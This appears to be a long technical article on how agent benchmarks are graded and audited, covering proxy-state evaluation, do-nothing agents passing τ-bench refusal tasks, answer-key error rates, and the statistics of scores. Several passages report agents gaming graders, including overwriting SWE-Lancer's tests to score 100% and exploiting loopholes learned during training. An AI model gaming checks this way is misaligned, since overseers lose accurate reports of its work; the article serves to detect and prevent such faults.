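All these methods need an environment whose state a program can read, and building one can take a long time. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) describe proxy-state evaluation, a less laborious substitute they developed at PayPal. It uses a language model to infer what the database would contain.

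An author writes down the customer's goal, the facts about the account and the expected end state. Language models then simulate the customer and the tools. If the agent asks to add $200 to a balance, a model writes a reply that fits the facts, but no real balance changes. Another model, the state tracker, records the new balance if the reply indicates success. After every call, the tracker infers the state from the whole history, because updating its previous version could let errors accumulate. At the end, a judge model compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with what the author expected.

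To measure the tracker's accuracy, three people examined 50 of its updates and found 92% correct. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Chuang and colleagues also had two experts label 50 conversations, and they state that agreement between people and the judge exceeds 90%. But on the most important question, whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal, the experts and the judge all agreed only 82.7% of the time. They agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the simulated customer had invented information, and equally often on whether the simulated tools had. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the claim.

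Scores also depend on the judge. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the usual judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rates of five agents fell by 5 to 12 points, but their ranking stayed the same. A team can therefore use the method to compare agents as long as the supporting models stay the same, but a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of real customers would get what they asked for.

The inferred state also depends on the transcript. A grader using it would catch the travel agent that never added the quiet-room request, because the transcript would contain no call to change the booking, but would miss a real tool that reports success and saves nothing. The method is most useful while a team is still designing its tools. Once a test copy of the real database exists, the grader should read that instead.

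## How can an agent pass without doing the task?

An agent that stops immediately, without answering the customer or calling a tool, passes 19 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks (38%), Zhu and colleagues reported in July 2025. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, checks the fare rules and refuses. A refusal changes no records, so the correct end state is identical to the starting database. These tasks also require no particular text in the agent's messages, so an agent that does nothing earns the full reward.

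### Scoring below an empty agent

Some working agents score lower than the 38% that an empty agent gets. An agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks. GPT-5 scored 30%, GPT-4.1 16% and DeepSeek R1 10%. DeepSeek R1 passed 5 tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an empty agent passes, presumably by changing bookings it should have left alone.

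The empty agent is still useless, since it fails all of the other 31 tasks. The trouble is that the score mixes two abilities. If r is an agent's success rate on refusals and w is its success rate on the other tasks, then

score = 0.38r + 0.62w

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%. If it handled every refusal correctly, it completed 26% of the other tasks, and if it got every refusal wrong, it completed 87% of them. Reporting the pass rates on refusals (r) and on the other tasks (w) separately removes this ambiguity. Running more trials doesn't help, because the empty agent passes the same 19 tasks every time. Its pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, stays at 38% however large k is, while a working agent's pass^k usually falls as k grows.

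The retail tasks have fewer refusals, and the empty agent passes 6% of them. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that writes out the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks require only text from the records, and τ-bench accepts that text anywhere in the agent's messages.

τ²-bench still has this fault. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined 146 of its airline and banking tasks. In 24 of them, all airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing, and an agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of those 24.

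An agent can also avoid the work by handing it to someone else. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail task in which a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transfers her to a human without returning anything, and passes because the expected database is also unchanged. Experts who read the transcript judged this a failure. If they were right, the answer key should probably have included the returns, so the pass may be due to a wrong key as much as to a lenient grader.

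### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues found the do-nothing result while developing the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a list of 43 checks for people who build or use task sets. They began with 17 sets that major AI companies had used to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They drew the checks from good practices in these sets, published reports of faults, methods from software testing and their own experience building task sets.

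Most of the checks concern two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. The remaining checks cover reporting. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten task sets and found faults in task validity in seven, faults in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. Some faults, including some broken OSWorld tasks, lowered scores rather than raising them.

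Three checks apply directly to comparing end states:

- **The answer key should include every state that a successful agent could leave.** Otherwise the grader will fail correct work.
- **The grader should check irrelevant state as well as relevant state.** *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a file task in which the grader accepted a result containing eleven extra placeholder files.
- **The target should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to reach it.** An unchanged database is the extreme case, since the agent starts there.

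τ-bench meets the rule about irrelevant state, because it compares the whole database, but breaks the rule about trivial targets. WebArena and OSWorld do the opposite. Their targets usually require real changes, but their graders look only at the parts of the environment that the task concerns.

The assessments also have weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as their example of a failure of task validity, but on their score sheet they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and list the fault under outcome validity. They also credit OSWorld with accepting every valid end state, citing OSWorld's own paper, although XLANG Lab had to repair many OSWorld graders that rejected valid ones. Running the grader on known cases is a much better way to find such faults than reading a task set's documentation.

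*Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific machine-learning problems, applies the checklist to its own design and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

### Repairing a refusal task

Refusal tasks should stay in the set, because customers do ask for things a company can't give them. Grading these tasks requires evidence that the agent made the right decision.

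Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but her fare is non-refundable. One solution is to give the agent a tool that closes the request with an outcome and a reason. The answer key then contains a row that the starting database lacks, with "declined" and "non-refundable fare", so the empty agent fails. *WebArena Verified*, which rewrote WebArena's graders, does something similar for tasks that can't be completed. It requires a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", where the original accepted a catch-all "N/A".

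The reason for a refusal matters because an agent might refuse everything. If the tool offers five reasons and they are equally common in the task set, an agent that always gives the same one will pass only a fifth of the tasks that call for refusal. If nearly all of those tasks involve non-refundable fares, it could pass nearly all of them by always giving that reason, so the task author should vary the reasons. The simulated customer's brief should also leave out the reason, because a customer who says "I know my ticket is non-refundable" gives the agent the answer.

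Some systems do not normally record a refusal. A judge model can then check one narrow point, such as whether the agent told the customer that her fare does not allow refunds.

Adding a second version with a refundable ticket helps here, as a second version did for the return-period task. If the agent earns credit only for passing both versions, one that always refuses or always refunds earns nothing. An agent that ignores the fare and issues a refund with probability p passes both with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

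### Evidence that does not prove the result

An agent can also pass when the grader looks for a sign of success that can appear even if the agent hasn't done the task. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults raised WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some of WebArena's graders checked only whether the reply contained the expected text, so an agent could list many possible answers and pass if one was right. For tasks that could not be completed, the judge model accepted an empty reply. In another task, an agent was asked how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. It answered 45 minutes and 8 minutes, and the judge passed it although these add up to 53 minutes and the answer key said 63.

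Besides replacing both methods, *WebArena Verified* requires the agent to state whether it was retrieving data, changing something or only navigating. An agent that should have retrieved data could pass the original benchmark by opening the right page and stopping there, but it now fails.

The effects were larger in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in copies of web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader searched a log for a certain command, but the command appeared there whether or not the attack had worked. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%. For another kind, the grader checked whether anything had contacted a particular server. The agent was supposed to make the application contact the server, but it could do so directly instead. Zhu and colleagues noticed in trial runs that agents passed this check suspiciously often. Success rates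 fell by 10% when the developers blocked direct contact.

In both cases, the grader accepted a by-product of success as proof of success. A test author can look for this mistake by asking how else the by-product could appear. If a failed attempt would also produce it, or if the agent could produce it without touching the system it is meant to change, the grader needs to inspect the result itself.

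*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents can pass tasks in MedAgentBench, which uses simulated health records, without changing any record. When an agent tries to add or change a record, the software checks the format of the request and replies that the request "executed successfully", but changes nothing. The grader then relies on this message and checks the content of the request. MedAgentBench's developers chose this simplification and documented it in their paper, but the agent is never told. The score is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can write the correct request, but not of whether any patient's record is right.

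A grader also shouldn't rely on values that the agent can enter freely. In the purchasing tasks that Rana and Ivanov generated, the agent has to buy goods at the lowest cost and can type the unit price into a purchase order. A grader that added up those prices would reward an agent for entering a very small number. Their grader calculates the cost from the suppliers' actual offers and separately checks that the price on the order matches. No trial with a perfect score had a claimed cost below that of the best possible solution.

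### Keeping the answer key away from the agent

An agent's score measures very little if the agent can read the answer key, and nothing if it can change the grader. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests where the agent could overwrite them, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The graders for these three benchmarks ran the tests in an environment that the agent's work could alter, then took the reported results as correct.

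Hiding the key in a folder or behind a password is therefore not enough. For programming tasks, *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) proposes keeping the expected answers in a separate process, outside the environment where the agent works. Suppose the agent must write a program that picks out every second letter of a word. The tester runs the program on "abcdef" inside the environment and sends only the output to the grader, which compares it with "ace". The grader ignores reports that the tests passed, so a false one has no effect. The grader can also choose some inputs at random after the agent has finished, so even an agent that knew the grader's code could not prepare the answers.

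This separation is easier when the agent works only through booking or refund tools, as in τ-bench, because it can't access the files.

But secrecy can't fix a weak answer key. The empty agent never sees the key, and passes anyway.

### Testing the grader with known answers

Before using a grader on real agents, its author can run it on attempts whose correct verdicts are already known:

| What to run | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
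|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Fails every task | The answer key accepts the starting state |
| An agent that states the required text and claims success but changes nothing | Fails every task that requires a change | The grader relies on the message |
| An agent that makes valid tool calls with random values | Passes no more often than chance predicts, usually close to 0% | The target is too easy to hit |
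| The reference solution with one necessary step missing or one value wrong | Fails | The grader does not check a requirement |
| The reference solution plus an unrelated change | Fails | The grader misses collateral changes |
| The reference solution | Passes | The task, solution or grader is broken |
| A correct solution that takes a different route | Passes | The grader is too strict |

The empty agent and the random agent expose different faults. An agent that makes random changes will usually fail a refusal task that the empty agent passes. If the task is to switch a setting on, the empty agent fails, but an agent that sets it at random passes half the time. If the agent must choose one of 20 flights and one of 3 payment methods, that chance falls to 1 in 60. These runs take little compute, yet of the ten task sets that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for AI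 assistants, reported the score of a trivial agent, which used a search engine.

Nearly correct solutions are the most revealing, because a grader can reject an empty agent and still miss important mistakes. Zhang and colleagues made such "near-misses" by removing a step from the reference solution or changing one value slightly. They also made equivalent solutions by adding harmless steps, such as an extra lookup. The τ²-bench graders accepted every equivalent solution, but on the near-misses the results were mixed:

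| Result | Tasks, out of 146 |
|---|---|
| The grader gave the expected verdict on every attempt | 89 |
| It rejected the empty agent but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| The correct end state was the starting state | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the graders caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. Some of the near-misses they accepted may have skipped a step that only reads information, which would not change the records.

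Near-misses exposed more serious faults in other task sets. In *Agents' Last Exam*, which has a separate grading program for each task, 27 of the 82 graders tested accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In one task, the agent processes customers' transactions. The grader compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another grader passed a medical survival analysis in which random numbers replaced the survival times. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to the reference solution after Zhang and colleagues removed one block of its changes.

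A damaged solution can still be correct. Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0 by cutting the reference script short or corrupting a file it had produced, and the official tests accepted 44. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10 were false passes. Without the manual check, all 44 would have counted as false passes, more than four times the real number.

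*SWE-ABS* (2026) improves the tests for programming tasks by running them on altered solutions, some wrong and some still correct. If a wrong solution passes, a test is missing, and any tests that a correct one fails are too strict.

An author can also test these checks by deliberately breaking the grader and seeing whether they detect the fault. Chen did this with 21 faulty versions of a grader in τ-bench's shop, its airline and an invented domain. Some versions passed every agent, some ignored the database, and some gave verdicts that depended on the order of the trials. In 57 combinations of version and setting, the faulty grader's behavior measurably differed from the original's. Chen's eight checks caught 54 of these, while a simpler set caught 34. The most useful check was a pair of attempts that should fail, one that does nothing and one that only says the right words. It caught 15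 combinations that every other check missed.

All three misses involved a grader that hides its own errors. The checks also could not detect a grader that accepts a longer number containing the expected one, because Chen's test cases did not include a nearly correct number. Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so the result of 54 out of 57 is weak evidence of how many unknown faults the checks would find.

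Faults in the tools are harder to detect this way. According to its documentation, a τ²-bench telecom tool adds mobile data only to active lines, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the check for this was disabled. The tool added 40 GB to a customer's suspended line and drafted a bill for $80. None of the reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended line, so replaying them does not reveal the problem. The researchers constructed runs that made this improper change, and the grader passed them with the faulty tool but failed them after the tool was repaired. To find such faults, an author has to test each tool against its description, including with requests that it should reject.

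### How often do agents pass wrongly?

A grader that could accept wrong work may rarely do so, because ordinary agents don't produce every possible mistake. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 112 trials of τ²-bench's retail tasks and found 3 false passes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a manual check of every trial the repaired OSWorld graders had passed found no false passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues also found none in 420 trials of their own task set, Tool-Veritas, where a program checks the state first and a judge model cannot overrule a failure. The grader was somewhat strict as a result, failing 19 trials that the experts would have passed.

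Graders written by a model are much less reliable. *VeriCUA* (2026) measured how often they passed trials that had failed. The rate was 16.9% for phone tasks in AndroidWorld, 21.7% for scientific software in ScienceBoard and 25.9% for desktop tasks in OSWorld. One cause was graders that looked for the result in the wrong place. *VeriCUA*'s own method inspects the application before writing the checks, which reduced the rate in AndroidWorld to 7.7% but left 18% of the trials undecided.

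Low rates of false passes may not last if developers also use the grader to train agents. Training rewards whatever passes, so an agent that finds a loophole by chance will learn to use it again. *ARE* (2025), which describes Meta's platform for building and testing agents, reports that this happened and that the team added a check on whether the agents' messages made sense. A team that trains against its own grader should keep reading a sample of the passes, especially after a sudden rise in the score.

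## How often is the answer key wrong?

Princeton's leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists problems with the grading or wording of 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. It cites *SABER* (2025), for which Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. They concluded that errors in the tasks limited any agent's score to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline requests and 53 of the 115 retail requests lacked a necessary detail.

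The error rate of the same 50 tasks is therefore about 30% if it counts tasks that a correct agent cannot pass, 48% if it counts tasks with any known fault, and 62% if it counts tasks with a vague request. An agent can still pass a task with a vague request if the simulated customer happens to choose the outcome in the answer key.

### What the audits found

Sierra released τ³-bench, an expanded version of its task set, in March 2026. Sierra's code repository lists more than 75 fixes based on Amazon's audit. These fixes removed wrong actions from answer keys, clarified requests and corrected impossible conditions. The number of tasks fixed may be lower, since one task may have needed several fixes. According to the repository, the fixes were in the airline, retail and banking tasks, but Sierra's announcement mentions airline, retail and telecom.

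*WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 web tasks in WebArena, which led to the 11% reduction in false fails described earlier. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, before its release in April 2024. Users still reported about 300 problems, which took a team of about ten people two months to fix. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, later examined the 361 tasks in the repaired set. One author inspected every task and another reviewed a random sample. They concluded that about 10% still had errors serious enough to make the task invalid.

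Terminal-Bench 2.0 also went through careful checks before release, including human review, review by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat its graders. Within months, there were more than 50 open reports from users of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed, which found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each independently reviewed by three software engineers before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had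 trouble with, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Even if the other 362 tasks had no serious faults, the rate would be about 16%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 as broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286, identified 249 as broken. Both totals may be too low, because the other 445 tasks received only the automated check.

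The highest rates come from text-to-SQL, in which a system turns a question into a database query and the answer key is a query that a person wrote. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an agent to test the stored queries in two popular sets against their databases. Two researchers then independently judged each flagged example. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples from BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those from Spider 2.0-Snow. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had found errors in 32.3%.

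In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted wrong verdicts instead of faulty tasks. They examined 150 trials graded as failures from five web and desktop task sets. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task correctly, and in 7 the task was impossible. Wrong verdicts ranged from 0 of 24 in WorkArena, whose graders check records in a business system, to 5 of 23 in both WebArena and AssistantBench. The samples are too small to rank the five sets.

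| Task set | Who checked | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Princeton, citing Cuadron and colleagues | 24 of 50 (48%) | Tasks with a known fault |
| τ³-bench | Sierra and outside contributors | More than 75 | Fixes |
| WebArena | *WebArena Verified* | About 11%, after a review of 812 tasks | Reduction in false fails for one agent |
| OSWorld, before repair | XLANG Lab | About 300 | Problems that users reported |
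| OSWorld, after repair | Epoch AI | About 10% of 361 | Tasks with serious errors |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues | 28 of 89 (31%) | Tasks in need of repair |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 82 of 138 (59%) | Faulty tasks among those o3 often failed |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 200 or 249 of 731 (27% or 34%) | Broken tasks, according to agents with a researcher or to engineers |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Jin and Zhu | 52.8% of 498 | Examples with a wrong query or an ambiguous question |
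| Spider 2.0-Snow | Jin and Zhu | 62.8% of 121 | Examples with a wrong query or an ambiguous question |
| Five web and desktop sets | Dong and colleagues | 23 of 150 (15%) | Failed trials with a wrong verdict |

Averaging these figures makes no sense, because the auditors defined errors differently. Jin and Zhu count any ambiguity in the question as an error. Epoch AI's reviewers found many OSWorld requests ambiguous at first, but counted only the errors that ruined a task. Epoch AI has also called the error rate of SWE-bench Verified "relatively low", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of at least 16% unless the two organizations define a faulty task differently. Still, most of these sets had serious checks before release, so a team that has written its own tasks and never audited them should probably expect at least one in ten to be faulty.

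### Four causes

Some answer keys are wrong. One key in τ-bench's shop exchanges item 8069050545 for itself, although an exchange must be for a different version of the product. In an airline task, the key gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wants to do neither. Such an error can cause a false pass as well as a false fail, because an agent that breaks the policy in the same way will match the key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that a replay cannot reveal because the stored answer and the replay share them.

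A second cause is an unclear request. Cuadron and colleagues found customers in τ-bench who ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file, but the key accepts only one. SWE-bench Verified also has a coding task that describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three, because the original programmer fixed all three at once. Models often fix the bug in the description but fail the tests for the other two.

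People do not always agree on whether a request is clear enough. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align text boxes on several slides, and some of the boxes are grouped. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the request was fatally ambiguous, while the other made a best guess that matched the key.

In other tasks the request is clear but the grader is too strict. In one OSWorld task, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires both times to be set to noon. In a SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentions, so a correct repair without a function of that name fails.

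CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the code from scientific papers and answer questions about the results, had a subtler version of this fault. Its developers ran each paper's code three times and used the variation between runs to set a range of acceptable answers. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, and the grader rejected answers that differed from it only by a rounding error.

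*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark developers' own agent software and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developers then read the model's answers, marked eight tasks as correct that the grader had mishandled, and removed one impossible task, which raised the score to 95%. The change of agent software accounted for 36 of the 53 points gained and the corrections for only 17, though people sometimes cite the whole jump as an example of bad grading. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* introduces a corrected version of the set, CORE-Bench v1.1.

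The task that the developers removed had worked when they wrote it, but it required a dataset from a web address that has since gone dead. This is an example of the fourth cause, a change outside the test. Websites are a frequent source of such changes. Zhu and colleagues found that new layouts, addresses and features had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, partly because the graders looked for particular elements in each page's code. They estimate that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 points. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because the 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46, and the agent would have lost that much only if it had done all of them correctly.

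Buchanan and colleagues sorted the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 by cause, allowing more than one cause per task. In 16 tasks, the request and the grader didn't match. This category includes both unclear requests and over-strict graders, since an author can often fix the mismatch by changing either one. Outside changes affected 12 tasks, compared with 9 in the release notes, and 8 tasks had problems with the environment, such as too little memory.

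### What the errors do to a score

Let t be an agent's true success rate. Let f be the chance that the grader fails a trial that the agent did properly, and p the chance that it passes a trial that the agent did not do properly. The observed success rate o consists of the real successes that the grader accepts and the real failures that it also accepts:

o = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)p

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of trials, but errors in the answer key cause a fraction f = 10% of successes to be marked as failures and a fraction p = 5% of failures to be marked as successes. The agent's measured success rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. With the same error rates, an agent that succeeds in 70% of trials scores 64.5%. The gap between the two agents shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, because the errors multiply every gap by 1 − f − p, which here is 0.85.

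With these error rates, a perfect agent scores 90% and one that always fails scores 5%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is p/(f + p), which is one third in this example. Scores are too high for agents below that rate and too low for agents above it.

Adding tasks does not remove this bias. With 100 tasks, the 73% score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which includes the true value of 80%. With 10,000 tasks, the margin is less than 1 point, but the score is still 7 points too low, so the range no longer includes the true value. Running more trials of the same tasks doesn't help either, because an agent that does the right thing fails a task with a wrong key every time. A larger set helps only if the new tasks contain fewer errors, and the more tasks a team writes, the less time it has to check each one.

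A tester who knew the error rates could reverse the formula:

t = (o − p) / (1 − f − p)

This is less useful than it looks, because f and p can differ between agents. Suppose one agent has a true success rate of 80% but often finds valid solutions that the grader's author did not expect, so its false-fail rate is 10%. Another agent has a true success rate of 75% but solves tasks in conventional ways, so its false-fail rate is 2%. If both have a false-pass rate of 5%, the weaker agent scores about 75% and the stronger one 73%.

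Training data can also make the error rates unequal. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. On a faulty task like this, a model trained on the original solution has an advantage over an equally capable model that was not.

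The errors also become easier to notice as agents improve. Take a grader with 10% false fails and no false passes. If an agent's true success rate is 20%, only about 2% of its recorded failures are wrong. If the true rate is 95%, about 66% of them are. This helps explain why CORE-Bench's developers missed their grading errors at first. The best agents scored about 20% when they created the set, and almost all the failures were real. It also means that Dong and colleagues' finding, that 10.7% of recorded failures were false fails, is not a value for f. For an agent that scored 50%, it would correspond to an f of about 10%, but for one that scored 90%, only about 1%. (Both calculations assume no false passes, which Dong and colleagues did not look for.)

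Repaired task sets show how large the effect can be in practice. Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench before and after their corrections, averaging three runs each time:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

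GPT-5 went from last to first in the airline tasks, rising 34 points from 45.3% to 78.9%. Wrong keys probably account for only part of that rise. If they capped scores at 70%, an agent with a true success rate of 78.9% should have scored about 55% on the original set. The clearer requests probably also made the tasks easier.

In Terminal-Bench, the repairs changed scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost the same. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means identical, and no agent moved more than three places. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. Agents had passed each of them in at most 15% of trials before the grader was fixed and in more than half afterward. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version, partly because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them to solve. Some repairs also made graders stricter.

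Jin and Zhu found much larger changes in ranking when they corrected 100 examples from BIRD's larger development set and retested 16 agents. Some agents moved by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score increased from 62% to 81%. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32. With error rates above 50%, as in BIRD Mini-Dev, a leaderboard is weak evidence of which of two agents is better.

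### How to audit a task set

As in pilot trials, the best tasks to check first are those that agents rarely or never solve. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and the CORE-Bench developers checked answers from Claude Opus 4.5 that their grader had rejected. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for odd patterns of success. If an agent fails tasks that look easy, those tasks may be impossible, and if it solves only hard tasks, it may have found a shortcut.

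An audit of failures misses false passes, so auditors should also check a sample of passed trials. The results also depend on which agent failed. For *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected set of data-engineering tasks, researchers audited one agent's failures because each full run took days and cost hundreds of dollars. They acknowledge that other agents might have exposed other errors. To estimate the error rate for a whole set of tasks, auditors also need a random sample of those tasks.

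The next step is to rerun every reference solution, which costs little and is a good way to find changes outside the test. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, inexpensive models that audited the tasks often gave conflicting answers about whether something outside the test had changed, but every change they found had also broken the reference solution.

Someone then has to read the transcripts, including any screenshots. Dong and colleagues had two models judge the failed trials with and without screenshots. Without them, one model detected 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

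Whoever reviews a failure must decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for this. If the agent overlooked a requirement in the request, the agent was wrong. If the agent could not have worked out what the tests check from the request, the files and the standard knowledge of the field, the task is faulty, even if the agent made other mistakes.

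At least two experts should make this decision independently. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers formed an opinion from the request, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. This order makes them less likely to just agree with the software. Comparing the experts' verdicts before they discuss them shows how reliable the audit is. Dong and colleagues had two models and two groups of people review the same 104 trials, and the share of trials in which each found a wrong verdict ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. These trials included every case on which the models had disagreed, so the spread would be smaller in an ordinary sample. It is still a good reason to report who made the judgments along with the error rate.

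Language models can do much of the searching for errors. Jin and Zhu's agent was right about 83% of the BIRD examples it flagged, and it found more errors than an earlier team of human experts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a method that checks the request, answer key, grader and environment without running an agent on the task. The method reports several findings as a single error if one fix would resolve them all, which prevents inflated counts.

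Tools that flag faulty tasks are not accurate enough to decide on their own which tasks to repair. On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues' workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair (57.1% precision), and missed another 8 (71.4% recall). On 34 tasks from a different collection, it flagged 14, and people confirmed 12 of these. The faults it missed there included a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. A person has to approve any repair the workflow proposes.

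A person who reports a faulty task may propose a bad repair. Some of the proposals that Buchanan and colleagues received merely loosened a pattern in the grader until a particular answer passed. A good repair makes the grader accept any solution that satisfies the request and reject any that does not. It may also change the task's difficulty, and Buchanan and colleagues record that change instead of adjusting the task to restore its old pass rate.

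### When to rerun, regrade or reuse results

Repairing a test can make its old scores hard to compare with new ones. XLANG Lab has continued to improve OSWorld since the major repair of July 2025, and Epoch AI found that about 10% of the requests had changed since then. Two OSWorld scores from different months may therefore come from different versions of the test.

Terminal-Bench now avoids this with three-part version numbers, such as 4.0.0. The part that changes tells testers what to do:

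| Part of the number | What has changed | Existing results |
|---|---|---|
| First | The tasks, requests, data, tools or computing resources | Run the trials again |
| Second | The grader, for example to accept more valid solutions or close a loophole | Grade the old trials again |
| Third | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution, or a dependency that now has a fixed version | Keep the old scores |

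Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks, removed 8 and changed the computing resources, so testers had to run all their agents again.

After a task is corrected, its old trials still count only if the correction doesn't change the test the agent faced. In one τ-bench task, the answer key charged a customer's baggage to the wrong gift card. The agent never sees the key, so correcting it requires only regrading the old trials, if the tester saved their end states. If the author instead rewrites the brief so that the customer names a card, the conversation may go differently, and the old trials no longer count.

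Pinning a dependency to one version is less clear-cut. If the dependency changed before it was pinned, some of the old trials may have run in a different environment from the others. Rerunning the task would be safer, even though the rule allows testers to keep the old scores.

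## How many tasks does a set need?

The right number of tasks depends on how the score will be used. A team choosing between two versions of its agent may only need to know which is better, but a team deciding whether an agent can issue refunds unsupervised needs to know how often it fails, and may have to rule out even rare failures. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) recommends deciding before the test how large an improvement would justify choosing one agent over another. The size of that improvement largely determines how many tasks the set needs, because detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many.

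### The margin of error

Suppose an agent would pass a fraction p of all the tasks a team could have written, and the team tests it on a random n of them. Each task scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its score has a variance of p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent, the variance of their average is n times smaller. The square root of that variance is the *standard error*, a measure of how far the observed success rate typically falls from p:

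SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of such tests, the observed rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of p, a distance called the 95% margin of error. Since p is unknown, testers use the observed rate in the formula instead.

With 50 tasks and a 60% success rate, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069 and the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 500 tasks, the margin of error is about 4 points.

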